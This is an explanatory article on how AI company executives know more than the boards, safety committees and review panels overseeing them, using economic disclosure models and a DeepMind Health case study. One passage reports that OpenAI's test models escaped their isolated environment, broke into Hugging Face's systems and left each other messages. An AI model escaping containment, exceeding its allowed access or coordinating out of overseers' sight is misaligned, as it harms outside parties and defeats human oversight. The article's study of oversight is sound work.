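# Information asymmetry between AI company executives and the boards and panels that oversee them

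## Who oversees AI companies and how they learn what the company is doing

Directors, board committees, outside ethics boards and review panels are responsible for checking the executives of companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). Most of these overseers work part-time, and they get most of their information about the company through the executives they are supposed to check. There is an information asymmetry when executives know things relevant to an overseer's task that the overseer does not.

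Executives at every large company know more about the business than the people who oversee them. This problem has drawn particular attention in AI because some overseers help decide whether a new model is safe to release, and the company holds most of the evidence on that question.

Three cases have left enough of a public record to study. DeepMind Health, the medical arm of the London AI company DeepMind, appointed a panel of outside reviewers in 2016 and let them see what they asked for. Axon, the American maker of Tasers, promised to consult its ethics board. Nine members resigned in June 2022 after the company announced plans for Taser-armed drones in schools without consulting them. The board of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, and directors later said he had kept some things from them and described others inaccurately.

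### The kinds of overseer

Of the bodies that oversee an AI company, the board of directors has the strongest position because it appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and its decisions bind the company. Shareholders normally elect the board. An independent director is a board member who does not work for the company and has no material financial tie to it. Boards of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American listed companies, met an average of 7.1 times a year, down from 8.1 in 2015, according to Spencer Stuart's *2025 U.S. Board Index* (2025). The number of meetings ranged from 2 to 28.

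At Anthropic and OpenAI, shareholders do not choose the whole board. A trust with a duty to the public interest elects some of Anthropic's directors. At OpenAI, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of the company that builds the models. However, the Foundation's board and the company's board consist largely of the same people. In September 2026, the advocacy campaign Not For Private Gain (2026) found that only one Foundation director did not also sit on the company's board. The Foundation has since announced a second, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

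A board committee is a group of directors that the full board assigns to one subject. The board chooses the members and determines how binding the committee's decisions are. In the S&P 500, audit committees meet an average of 8.1 times a year, compensation committees 5.6 times and nominating committees 4.7 times.

The powers of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees the company's safety decisions, have changed considerably over time. When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May of that year, it could only make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was a member. OpenAI later made it independent under Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and gave it authority, along with the full board, to delay a release. Since the company's restructuring in October 2025, it has been a committee of the Foundation's board and can require the company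 to halt a release. Outsiders cannot tell how far its powers reach, because OpenAI has published neither the relevant contract nor its interpretation of what counts as a safety and security decision.

Kolter has an observer seat on the company's board but is not a director. He can attend board meetings and receive board papers, but he cannot vote. Fortune (2025) reported that his agreed terms are "full observation rights". An observer gets the same information as the directors, with the same gaps.

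An advisory board is a group of outside experts whose advice the company may reject, and it has no powers under company law. Most ethics boards at AI companies are advisory. The business school IMD describes the typical one as a sounding board that leaders may consult on anything from product design to the use of data. It says most members are usually external advisers whom the company appoints. Boards may meet rarely, as Axon's did, with two official meetings a year and informal contact in between. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on what stays up on Facebook and Instagram, is an exception among outside boards because Meta agreed by contract to follow its rulings.

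A review panel also consists of outsiders whom the company appoints, and its recommendations do not bind the company either. It examines work that is under way or finished and usually publishes its findings, so it influences the company mainly through publicity. Panels meet on different schedules, which their terms of reference tend to tie to a periodic report. A panel can still do its job if it learns of a product after the launch, when an ethics board would have little left to advise on.

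### From the engineer to the board paper

When engineers run a safety test on a new model, they have the logs, the scores and any results that nobody can explain. A team leader writes up the test for a manager, who combines it with reports from other teams and sends the result to an executive or an internal safety group. After the executives decide what to do, their staff condense these summaries into a paper or slides for the overseer, often for a meeting scheduled months in advance.

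Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its published policy on dangerous capabilities, a group of internal leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for a model, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. Leadership also briefs the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases, so the committee receives evidence about the decision from the people who made it. These steps may change, because OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

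Overseers can receive information late simply because they meet infrequently. A board that meets seven times a year goes about seven weeks between meetings, and a project can go from proposal to announcement between the meetings of a body that meets twice a year. In a survey by the trade publication Corporate Board Member, 53% of directors said they do not often receive real-time data between meetings.

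People leave out information at every level as reports move up the company, because each writer has to guess what the next reader needs. They can also change a report's meaning without intending to mislead. An engineer's "failed in 3 of 50 runs, cause unknown" may become "rare failures" in the manager's report and "no major concerns" on the slide. An executive who badly wants the launch can deliberately produce the same result by asking for a shorter slide.

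Information about a problem sometimes barely gets past the staff who first see it. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain reconstructed the weeks before the disclosure. In May a team noticed that agents which should have been working separately were leaving each other messages, but did not understand what this meant. On 27 June responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, which staff patched before resuming the tests three days later.

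The campaigners could not establish whether anyone had told the Safety and Security Committee about the earlier failures. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document on how the company meets its legal duties, requires staff to notify the "appropriate internal teams" of an incident, and to notify the authorities when the law demands it. The document mentions the committee only in connection with changes to the framework itself. It also refers to an internal response plan, which may require more.

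### Information, power and expertise

Information asymmetry covers only what executives know and their overseers do not. If the warnings of May and June never got beyond the responders, the executives knew no more about them than the committee did, so there was no asymmetry between them at that point.

Information asymmetry is also distinct from two other conditions that make overseers ineffective. An overseer lacks power when it has the information it needs but cannot act on it, like an ethics board that reads every document and objects to a launch but cannot stop it. An overseer lacks expertise when it has the documents but cannot judge them. A rough test for information asymmetry is whether the overseer could do its job if it were given the complete file. If it still couldn't, the problem is its powers or its competence.

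Chief executives and directors, neither of whom are neutral judges, disagree about how often boards lack expertise. *2025 U.S. Board Index* (Anderson, Thornton and Daum, 2025) cites a survey in which 43% of chief executives said that their directors had expertise in the company's most pressing issues, compared with 63% of directors.

In practice the conditions affect each other. Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He said it had also asked for more data before the final review many other times, which delayed the model too. Executives have a good reason to answer a committee that can delay a launch, whereas an advisory board has no such power over them. Expertise also helps, because overseers have to know what to ask for.

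Collette Kirwan, John Redmond and Niamh Brennan argued in Board Agenda (2017) that boards need this asymmetry. Managers learn about the business from daily experience, and much of what they know is tacit, meaning they could not easily write it down. The board's knowledge is "secondary and mediated" because it comes from papers and presentations. Because directors know less, they ask questions, and managers then have to put into words what would otherwise stay unspoken. Directors who knew everything managers knew would have no important questions left. The scholarly paper behind the article, *Accountability processes in boardrooms* (2016), builds a conceptual model on the same idea.

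The argument is convincing for tacit knowledge but much weaker for a test result or a launch date, which an executive can pass on in one line. The three writers also concede that some governance failures happen because someone deliberately withholds information from the board. Their mechanism also depends on directors asking questions, and directors can only ask about something if they have some sign that it exists.

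### Four ways of not knowing

An overseer can fail to learn something in four ways, and a hypothetical product launch shows how they differ. Suppose a company called Tarn plans to release an AI homework tutor for schoolchildren on 20 March. The tutor remembers earlier conversations, and in 31 of 2,000 test sessions it repeated to one user something another user had told it in confidence. A committee of Tarn's board has to decide whether the launch is safe.

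An overseer has a limited view when its remit or access covers only part of what is relevant to its task. Tarn's rules entitle the committee to reports on whether the tutor's answers are correct and suitable for children. The data team is responsible for the tutor's memory and sends its reports elsewhere, so the committee never learns of the 31 sessions, even though every report it receives is accurate and on time.

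Late notice means the overseer learns of a matter when its view can have little or no effect on the decision. Tarn's executives send the full results, including the memory tests, on the evening of 19 March. By then, 400 schools have signed contracts and the teachers have completed their training.

Omission is failure to tell an overseer something relevant. At the committee's meeting on 1 March, Tarn's head of product has the memory results but presents only the findings on the tutor's answers. The committee is entitled to both. In the limited view, by contrast, the head of product only follows existing rules that restrict what the committee can be told.

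A misstatement is an inaccurate account, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. For example, Tarn's chief executive tells the committee that the privacy team has approved the launch, but the team has approved only a trial with adults. He may have lied or misread an email. Either way, the committee is probably worse off than if it had heard nothing, because it now has a reason to stop asking.

Half-truths fall between the last two. "The privacy team has tested the tutor" would be true but misleading. It counts as an omission because the speaker could correct the impression by adding a fact, without taking anything back.

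### Five information rights

An information right entitles an overseer to be told something, or to obtain it, even if executives object. A chief executive's habit of answering directors' questions promptly is not an information right, because the next chief executive can stop doing it. Some information rights come from the law, and others come from a company's own rules or from a contract. The law gives directors far stronger rights than it gives outside advisers.

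Advance notice is a duty to tell the overseer about a decision a fixed time before it takes effect. With 30 days' notice, Tarn's committee would have heard of the launch by 18 February. The duty covers the timing of the notice but not its contents, so a single line giving the date might be enough to comply.

A standing briefing is a report on set subjects that executives must give at fixed intervals, even if no one asks. If privacy is on Tarn's list of subjects, the head of product can no longer leave out the memory tests without creating a noticeable gap in the report. This protection covers only the subjects that whoever wrote the list foresaw.

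An inspection right lets the overseer see the company's own documents instead of executives' summaries. Tarn's committee could use it to read what the privacy team had approved, but it would need some idea of which document to ask for and someone with the time to read it. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, whose members are all part-time, has dedicated staff for its oversight work.

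Direct access to staff means that the overseer may speak to employees without the executives' permission and without an executive in the room. NC State's ERM Initiative, a university centre on risk management, lists access to management and off-site visits among the ways directors can get a full picture of a company. Engineers work below management and know things that were never written down, but talking to them helps only if they feel free to speak. In October 2026, a week after OpenAI had dismissed them, three safety researchers wrote directly to the Safety and Security Committee and two other bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, warned that the handling of their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI told reporters that the dismissals had nothing to do with speaking out.

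Independent verification is the right to have someone who does not answer to the executives check what they have reported. At Tarn, an outside laboratory would rerun the 2,000 sessions. This is the most expensive of the rights and the slowest to use, but it can catch an error in the company's own documents that an inspection would only find repeated there. AI companies do use outside testers. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI "may" seek the opinion of external experts, so the company decides whether to do so. Outside review would become an information right if the committee could order it.

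## Why executives share less than they know

Executives tell their boards a good deal that they have no duty to disclose, because they need approval for their plans and sometimes want advice. Since the early 1980s, economists have modelled what such executives leave out. Most of the models assume that the executive and the board want slightly different things and that both know it. That small difference is enough to keep the board from learning everything the executive knows, even if nobody lies outright.

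### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A board has formal authority over its chief executive and can reverse the executive's decisions. But a board that knows little will usually leave those decisions alone because its own choices might be worse, and the executive then has real authority.

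Their model can be applied to Tarn, the imaginary company with the AI homework tutor. Tarn has several possible launch plans, some bad enough that nobody wants to pick one without knowing what it would lead to. Suppose the board has a 20% chance of finding out for itself what each plan would lead to, and the chief executive has a 90% chance. They prefer different plans, but his favourite is worth on average 60% as much to the board as its own favourite. In 20% of cases, the board knows enough to impose its choice. In 72% (80% × 90%), only the executive knows, and the board approves what he proposes. In the remaining 8%, neither knows and no plan is launched.

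On average the board gets 63% of its best possible result (0.2 + 0.72 × 0.6). If it approved only plans it had checked itself, it would get 20%. Rubber-stamping is therefore sensible for a board in this position, although the executive then makes nearly three-quarters of the decisions.

Trust also gives the board less reason to learn more. Each extra percentage point of knowledge is worth 1 − αe to the board, where α is the value to the board of the executive's favourite plan (60%) and e is his chance of knowing the facts (90%). That comes to 0.46 of a point. If α rises to 90%, the gain falls to 0.19. A board that largely agrees with a well-prepared chief executive therefore has little reason to check him, and it will be poorly informed when they disagree.

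Urgency has a similar effect. Checking a proposal takes time, so the board checks less when a product will soon be out of date. Aghion and Tirole mention directors who have to rubber-stamp the annual report because they got involved only when the documents arrived. They also suggest, without modelling it, that an executive with a plan the board would dislike might deliberately submit it late. This could backfire, since a board that understood the tactic would check late proposals most closely.

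In the same model, the executive volunteers information only if he expects to do better under an informed board than by relying on his own chance, e, of getting his way. This requires β > e, where β is the share of his best result that he would get from the board's favourite plan. If β is 60% and e is 90%, he keeps quiet. The best-informed executives have the least reason to share. An executive whom nobody can overrule shares freely because he has nothing to fear, which would suggest that advisory boards hear more than directors do. However, Aghion and Tirole doubt that this last result would hold in a richer model.

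It also fits poorly with Zico Kolter's testimony that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which could delay a release, had often asked for more data before its final review. How much an executive discloses depends heavily on what happens if the overseer does nothing. Where a launch needs the board's approval, the board can refuse until the executive proves that the plan is not harmful, so an executive who stays silent loses the launch. Where the company may go ahead unless the board steps in, the board intervenes only if it discovers enough damage to justify stopping the launch. The executive then risks little by staying silent, because a board that hears nothing is unlikely to discover anything. A power to halt releases therefore gets a board less information than a rule that nothing launches without its consent.

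Closer control also makes an executive put less effort into finding good projects, because he expects the board to overrule his choice more often. Aghion and Tirole treat this as the main argument for leaving subordinates some freedom. With a safety committee, executives might put less effort into tests whose results the committee could use against them.

### What a board can believe

A board that cannot find something out for itself can ask the executive. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes how much an answer can convey when the listener cannot check it and the speaker faces no penalty for distorting it. Economists call such an answer cheap talk.

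Suppose the share of Tarn's 400 schools that are ready for the tutor is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the executive knows this share. The board wants to launch in exactly that share of schools, the executive wants to launch in a share larger by b, and both know b. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the share of schools where the tutor launches and the share that side wants.

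Let b be 0.1 and suppose half the schools are ready. If the board took the executive at his word, he would say 0.6. The board would see this coming and subtract 0.1, so he would say 0.7, and so on. No exact figure is credible, but a vaguer statement can be. Suppose he says only whether the share is below or above some cutoff a. The board then launches at the middle of the range he has indicated, which is a/2 or (1 + a)/2. He will tell the truth on both sides of the cutoff only if he is indifferent at the cutoff itself, so his ideal there, a + b, has to lie halfway between the two launches:

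a + b = ½ [a/2 + (1 + a)/2], which gives a = ½ − 2b.

With b at 0.1, the cutoff is 30%. The board launches in 15% of schools if the executive says the share of ready schools is low, and in 65% if he says it is high. If 29% of schools are ready, he would like to launch in 39%, which is slightly closer to 15% than to 65%, so he truthfully says the share is low. If 31% are ready, he would like to launch in 41%, which is closer to 65%, so he truthfully says it is high.

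He cannot credibly be more precise. With three or more ranges, each must be 4b longer than the one below it, and three such ranges fit between 0 and 1 only if b is less than 1/12. At b = 0.25 even the single cutoff disappears, because the formula gives a value of 0 and the executive would call the share high whatever the truth was. The board therefore ignores him and launches in half the schools.

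| Gap between executive and board (b) | Most the executive can credibly convey | Board's expected loss, compared with hearing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Which of three ranges, with cutoffs at 0.13 and 0.47 | 19% |
| 0.1 | Below or above 0.3 | 37% |
| 0.2 | Below or above 0.1 | 73% |
| 0.25 or more | Nothing | 100% |

The table shows the best case. There is always another outcome in which the board expects empty talk and the executive supplies it.

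When b is 0.1, a warning narrows the possibilities to a range of 0.3 and a reassurance narrows them only to 0.7, so the board learns more from bad news. The executive also loses from the vagueness. His expected loss is about 0.041, compared with 0.01 if he always reported the exact number and the board believed him. He would therefore want to bind himself in advance to exact reports if he could, and an information right is one way to bind him.

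The cheap-talk model assumes that lying carries no penalty, which is a strong assumption for real companies, where a chief executive who misleads directors risks his job and possibly a lawsuit. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* belongs to a line of work that includes such a penalty, which can make reports more informative. The cheap-talk model fits best where nobody could later prove a lie, as with a forecast or a general assurance that a team is comfortable with the launch.

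### Reading silence

Much of what a safety committee needs to know can be checked, because a test score, a launch date or a signed contract leaves a record. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately studied people who can withhold such facts but cannot falsify them. In one example from *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981), buyers assume that anything a salesman withholds about his product is unfavourable.

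Suppose Tarn's memory test gives a score from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely and higher scores safer. If the board treated silence as an average score of 50, any executive with a score above 50 would show it. Silence would then mean a score below 50, or 25 on average, so every executive with a score above 25 would show it. The argument repeats until only an executive with a score of 0 gains nothing by speaking. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked in practice, boards would hardly need information rights for verifiable facts, because executives would volunteer them to avoid looking worse than they were.

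The board can treat silence as proof of a bad result only if it knows that the executive has a result. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that when the board is unsure, an executive can hide bad results. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that nobody at Tarn has run the memory test. An executive with no result has nothing to report, and the board cannot distinguish his silence from that of an executive hiding a bad score. The executive then hides every score below 33. Half of all silences come from executives with no result, whose score would average 50, and half from executives hiding scores that average about 17. The board therefore treats silence as a score of about 33, so an executive with a lower score has no reason to disclose it.

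If p is the chance that no result exists, and scores run from 0 to 1, the executive hides everything below √p/(1 + √p). Even if p is only 1%, he can hide the worst 9% of scores.

A standing briefing works by reducing p. If Tarn's rules require the company to run the memory test every month and report the score on the first, the committee knows a result should exist. A missing score then means either bad news or a breach of the rules, and the committee has reason to act in both cases.

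The rule has to require the test as well as the report, or an executive could avoid a bad score by not testing. If the company wants to keep a test optional, the rule can require executives to say in the briefing if nobody has run it. An executive who hid a result would then have to make a false statement, which is much harder to excuse as an oversight than an omission. The rule should also specify which figures to report. Otherwise an executive could comply by calling memory performance "satisfactory", which would again leave the committee with a claim it cannot verify.

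Unravelling also depends on directors being willing to infer bad news from an executive's silence. A director who likes the chief executive may prefer to assume that the test is running late.

### Why a tougher board may hear less

*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005) examines boards whose directors both advise the chief executive and monitor him. It assumes that he likes advice but dislikes monitoring, because he may lose control as a result. The directors rely on him for facts about the company, and they do both jobs better when they know more.

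In the model, the chief executive first learns which set of projects is worth considering and chooses whether to tell the board. Directors have time to investigate only one set, so without his help they will probably investigate the wrong one. If the board's monitoring succeeds, the board chooses the project. Otherwise the chief executive chooses, after hearing any advice the board can give. Independent directors find it easier to oppose him, so they monitor harder. Sharing what he knows gets him better advice but also makes the board more likely to overrule him, and once the board is independent enough, he may tell it nothing. Shareholders can then do better with a friendlier board that monitors less, because the chief executive will tell it more.

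The size of the effect depends on how much he values control. If his ideal project is 0.1 away from the shareholders', as in the Tarn example, a fully independent board overrules him 1% of the time when he has told it nothing and about 4% of the time when he has briefed it. That difference of three percentage points would keep him quiet only if control were worth more than 1.7 to him, on a scale where choosing a project without advice is a loss of 0.08. These figures depend on an arbitrary scale for the cost of monitoring, so they are not estimates for a real company, but they do show that strict monitoring need not silence a chief executive. Silence is more plausible from a founder who would hate to lose control than from a hired manager.

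Punishing silence may not solve the problem. Adams and Ferreira argue that part-time directors may not know what information they need. If there is a good chance that the chief executive has nothing to report, punishing him for silence would often be unfair. Dye identified the same uncertainty about whether an executive has anything to report, and a standing briefing reduces it in the same way.

The model assumes that the chief executive decides whether the board learns about the company. A mandatory information right removes that assumption, so directors can monitor as closely as they like without learning less. Adams and Ferreira similarly conclude that making boards more independent is not enough to improve governance without better access to information.

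The right does not change the other assumptions. The chief executive still dislikes interference, so he has a reason to put less in writing. The information he holds in the model is also hard to cover with rules. The board would use it to decide where to look, so it is closer to the tacit knowledge that Kirwan, Redmond and Brennan described than to a test score.

Adams and Ferreira also considered splitting advising and monitoring between separate boards, as some European countries do. In their model, the chief executive tells the advising board everything but briefs the monitoring board only if he cares little about control. They quote an account of German companies that describes the flow of information from managers to supervisors as often "sparse". A committee that mainly checks the safety of releases resembles the monitoring board, because it offers executives little advice in return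 for their candour. If the model is right, such a committee should expect executives to volunteer the least information, so it has the most to gain from enforceable rights to information.

### What directors turn out to know

Researchers can rarely see what executives tell directors, so some have looked for evidence in share trades. American executives and directors have to report trades in their own company's shares, and Ravina and Sapienza used these reports in *What Do Independent Directors Know?* (2010). If executives withhold information from independent directors, the directors' purchases should perform worse than the executives'. The researchers compared 527,999 transactions at 10,654 companies from 1986 to 2003.

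Shares that executives bought beat the market by 12.1% over the next 180 trading days. Those that independent directors at the same companies bought did 2.12 percentage points worse, but still beat the market by about 10%. Independent directors also outperformed the market when they sold before bad news or a correction to the accounts. This is evidence against the claim that independent directors know almost nothing.

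The gap varied widely around this average. The researchers ranked companies by the number of provisions restricting shareholders' rights. The gap between directors and executives was about zero at the companies with the fewest restrictions and 6.1 points at those with the most, though it did not grow steadily in between. It was 4.91 points in the quarter of companies with the most volatile shares and 0.74 points in the quarter with the least volatile. Directors on audit committees seemed to do particularly well, beating executives on the same committees by 1.89 points. But in the same analysis, strictly independent directors on compensation committees did 17.67 points worse than executives, so the committee results look too erratic to rely on.

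Trading profits reflect only part of what a director knows. About half of independent directors trade in a given year, and those who do may be better informed than the rest. Executives cut back their trading around quarterly results more than directors do, possibly because of company rules and fear of prosecution, so their profits may understate their information advantage. Most importantly, the method detects knowledge that moves the share price, and a director could know that sales were about to jump without knowing that a safety test had failed.

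*What do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011) uses uncensored board minutes from eleven Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. The minutes cover a year at each company between 2007 and 2009 and record what each participant said in 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings. Of the 2,459 items discussed, 58% were updates that required no decision.

In the published version, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2013) report that boards disagreed with the chief executive 2.5% of the time. The boards asked for further information or an update on 8% of issues, and in 99% of cases they had only one option to consider. In 63% of meetings, though, the board asked for more information, took some initiative of its own or departed from the chief executive's proposal at least once.

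Neither the low rate of dissent nor the 8% figure measures what the directors did not know. Directors may have agreed because they were well informed or because they knew too little to object. An executive may also have dropped proposals he expected them to refuse, and directors may have settled disputes with him outside the meeting. The 8% figure misses matters that directors had no reason to suspect, because they could not ask about them.

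When one company had to replace a major strategic partner, its chief executive kept the board informed about the negotiations. Although the directors had formal authority throughout, he then chose the new partner himself and presented the choice as an update. The directors voted only on the legal papers, two meetings later.

At another company, the chief executive gave the board regular operational figures until they became so bad that he stopped. A standing briefing is meant to let directors see when information stops arriving. These directors could see it, but they still took many months to agree that he was the wrong person for the job. A briefing also needs someone who notices a missing report and asks for it the same week.

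### From these companies to AI companies

Newer evidence is thin. *Board meetings dynamics and information diffusion*, which came after the Israeli study, still reports that researchers can very rarely observe boards directly. It also points out that the usual substitute, counting meetings, is hard to interpret, because a board may meet more often when it is monitoring harder or when its outside directors need educating.

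The trading results probably understate how much less the overseers of AI companies know than the executives. Directors of a listed company can use outside analysts' work and externally audited accounts, while a safety committee has few independent sources about an unreleased model. Some of the widest gaps in the trading study were at volatile companies, and AI developers seem closer to those than to stable ones because a single model can change their prospects. Overseers who own no shares in the company also lack an investor's motive to find things out. In the study, directors with very small holdings trailed executives by up to 8.52 points.

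The index of shareholders' rights does not apply well to Anthropic and OpenAI, which restrict those rights on purpose so that a trust or a nonprofit can protect the public interest. A restriction that shields managers at an ordinary company might strengthen an overseer at these two. More generally, Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach point out in their survey of research on boards that a board's make-up and its behaviour influence each other, so a correlation between them does not show that changing one would change the other. For example, a company whose executives are already open may be more willing to appoint demanding directors.

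The Israeli minutes come from government-controlled companies whose directors earned between $185 and $350 a meeting, and most of the business was routine supervision. An AI safety committee deals with fewer and more urgent decisions, and executives may feel strong pressure to launch. In the cheap-talk model, such pressure means a larger b, the gap between what the executive and the board want. The 2.5% rate of disagreement is therefore a poor guide to how often a safety committee ought to object. The reasons executives stay silent apply to AI companies better than the percentages do, because they depend only on an executive knowing more than the board and wanting something different.

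## Access on request at DeepMind Health

Executives can keep overseers uninformed largely because they choose what to pass on. In 2016 DeepMind Health gave up much of that choice by inviting nine outsiders to ask about anything they liked. The division made software for hospitals in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). It belonged to DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, and by 2016 both were part of the holding company Alphabet.

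Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, picked the members of the Independent Review Panel himself. He wrote that the company needed people "to yell at us". None had worked with him before, and many had never met him. The members included Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal The Lancet, and the venture capitalist Eileen Burbidge. The panel elected Julian Huppert, a former member of Parliament, as chair.

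Under the arrangement, the panel could see the information it requested, but executives had no evident duty to volunteer anything else.

### The panel's terms

DeepMind announced the panel in February 2016 and said it would meet four times a year. In late April it had not yet held an official meeting, according to Business Insider's *A startup owned by Google is about to be scrutinised for processing* (2016). By then DeepMind had received the patient records that became the panel's main subject.

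The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) set out its terms in its first annual report. DeepMind Health provided £50,000 a year, and the panel decided how to spend it. The panel ran its own secretariat, set its own agenda and could hire any expert without the company's approval. Its members signed no non-disclosure agreements, so they could talk to journalists. Suleyman admitted that the company's lawyers had needed some convincing to accept this. The panel's only duty was to publish an annual report.

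The panel could inspect company documents, talk to staff and have outside experts check what the company reported. DeepMind's briefing document *Key Q and A for the Media* lists the logs of every access to patient data among the records the panel could examine. Suleyman and King (2017), in *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health*, described this as "full access to our work". The panel called it "almost unfettered access". Hetan Shah, who ran the Royal Statistical Society, told the Science Media Centre, a press office for scientists, that other companies handling sensitive data should copy the model.

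The reviewers soon ran short of time. They worked unpaid to signal their independence, but within a year some could not afford to continue. The panel also overspent its budget by £9,315, which DeepMind Health covered. The company then agreed to pay each reviewer £6,157 a year, the rate for a non-executive director in the NHS. For nine reviewers, that comes to £55,413 a year, more than the panel's original budget for experts and support staff.

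By its second report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) had agreed more formal rules with the company. Reviewers would serve for one year, extendable to about three, and attend at least three of the four meetings each year. The chair and a company representative would nominate new members, but DeepMind's head of applied AI, then Suleyman, would make the final decision. The executive whose work the panel reviewed could therefore reject a new reviewer.

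The company also asked for at least five working days' notice of anything the reviewers planned to publish outside their annual report, and a chance to respond, and the panel agreed. Neither annual report mentions a matching duty for DeepMind to warn the panel of the company's decisions. A written pledge between the reviewers and the company may have contained one, although the way the panel ended suggests it did not.

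### What the reviewers found out

In October and November 2015, the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals, sent DeepMind identifiable records of 1.6 million patients. DeepMind used them to test Streams, an app that alerts doctors and nurses to signs of acute kidney injury. After critical press coverage in 2016, the panel commissioned an opinion from Peter Wainman of the law firm Mills & Reeve on whether DeepMind had broken the law. The panel wrote the brief itself. DeepMind Health gave the firm unredacted documents and invited it to ask for more.

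Wainman concluded that DeepMind had acted only as a data processor, a company that handles data on another organisation's instructions. He found no evidence that it had breached its contracts or patients' confidence. Any legal fault in the testing therefore lay with the Royal Free, the hospital group that controlled the data. In the same week as the panel's report, Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner, ruled that the Royal Free had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act. One reason was that it had not adequately told patients about the test, according to the ruling in WiredGov's *Royal Free* (2017).

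The opinion carried more weight because the panel had chosen the lawyer, but it also shifted responsibility to an organisation the panel could not examine. The reviewers wrote that they had "no role in reviewing the actions of the Royal Free" and had not discussed the matter with it. medConfidential, which campaigns for the privacy of health records, complained that DeepMind accepted no responsibility and that its reviewers seemed happy with that. Its criticism of DeepMind goes too far, since the company said after the ruling that it had underestimated the complexity of the rules on patient data and "got that wrong". But the reviewers did little to press DeepMind about its responsibility. Their only stated concern about the data agreement was that the first version had been unclear.

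The panel asked three companies for proposals to test security and chose First Base Technologies, whose analysts spent two weeks testing the app, the servers and the data centre. They found 11 weaknesses, ten of low severity and one of medium severity. The tests gave the panel firmer evidence than an executive's assurance, but they covered only systems under DeepMind's control and left out the hospital's.

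A year later the panel relied more on the company's word. DeepMind Health said its design already limited the risk from some of the weaknesses. It described other fixes as "planned", including one that had to wait for changes to outside software. In its 2018 report, the panel nevertheless stated that the company had dealt with the issues and that another security audit was unnecessary that year.

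The panel's other experts found practical faults that executives might not have thought to report. Hu-Tech, a consultancy that studies how people use equipment, noted that clinicians could not use the screen while wearing surgical gloves. It also recommended changes to a button with the question "Will you see this person", which the panel's experts thought ambiguous. By the following year the company had replaced the yes-or-no answer with three options.

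The panel also read the company's hospital contracts without redactions and asked Wainman whether the published versions were redacted more than they should be. DeepMind Health was already publishing contracts before the panel's first report, but the panel asked it to make publication a firm policy. In its reply, DeepMind Health's *Independent Reviewers* (2017), the company promised to publish all its future NHS contracts in the same way. By June 2018, agreements with four NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals, were public.

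### Questions nobody asked

The panel did well on subjects it already knew to ask about. Newspapers had asked about the Royal Free data, and anyone reviewing a company that stores medical records would think to test its security. An overseer with access on request has more trouble with subjects that nobody has raised.

When the panel presented its first report in July 2017, reporters asked what DeepMind had originally intended to do with the hospital data. Huppert's "interpretation" was that the company had hoped to apply AI and stepped back after finding the data in worse shape than expected. The news site Quartz then asked whether the panel had discussed this with DeepMind. Burbidge replied that the panel had not talked to the company about how its plans for the Royal Free had changed.

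Why DeepMind took 1.6 million records was a central question in the public dispute. Its executives knew the answer and had told the reviewers they could ask anything, but after a year of work the reviewers' chair was still guessing. The company broke no known promise by not volunteering the history.

At the same briefing, Burbidge said that Streams used a "different kind" of AI. A DeepMind representative later told Quartz that she might have misspoken, because the app used no AI. Quartz took this as a sign that the reviewers had not worked out where DeepMind applied AI. It is weaker evidence of an information asymmetry than Huppert's guess, because the panel's own report correctly stated that Streams did not yet use machine learning. Burbidge's mistake about a fact available to her points to a problem of expertise or attention. Jon Baines, who chaired an association of data protection officers,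 told Quartz that the panel needed a data protection specialist. The reviewers had hired one, Wainman, but an outside lawyer answers the questions he is given and does not help the panel decide what to ask next.

The reviewers recognised that their first year had been largely reactive. For 2018 they wrote twelve principles on subjects such as privacy, reasonable profit and openness to staff concerns. DeepMind Health agreed to assess itself against each one every year, an arrangement close to a standing briefing.

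The first set of answers depended heavily on how the principles were worded. Under openness, the company said that staff with a concern could go to a manager, the clinical safety officer or, in confidence, the information governance manager, all of whom worked for DeepMind. The principle had asked only whether employees could speak up without fear, and the company did not list the reviewers among the people they could speak to. None of the twelve principles dealt with who owned or controlled DeepMind Health, so the company could have answered every one in full without disclosing a planned change of owner.

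### Outside DeepMind's walls

The panel also depended on documents that belonged to other organisations. After the regulator's ruling, the Royal Free had to commission an audit of how DeepMind processed its data, and hired the law firm Linklaters. It published the results on 13 June 2018. King (2018) acknowledged in *Royal Free London publishes findings of legal audit in use of Streams* that three of the recommendations concerned DeepMind Health.

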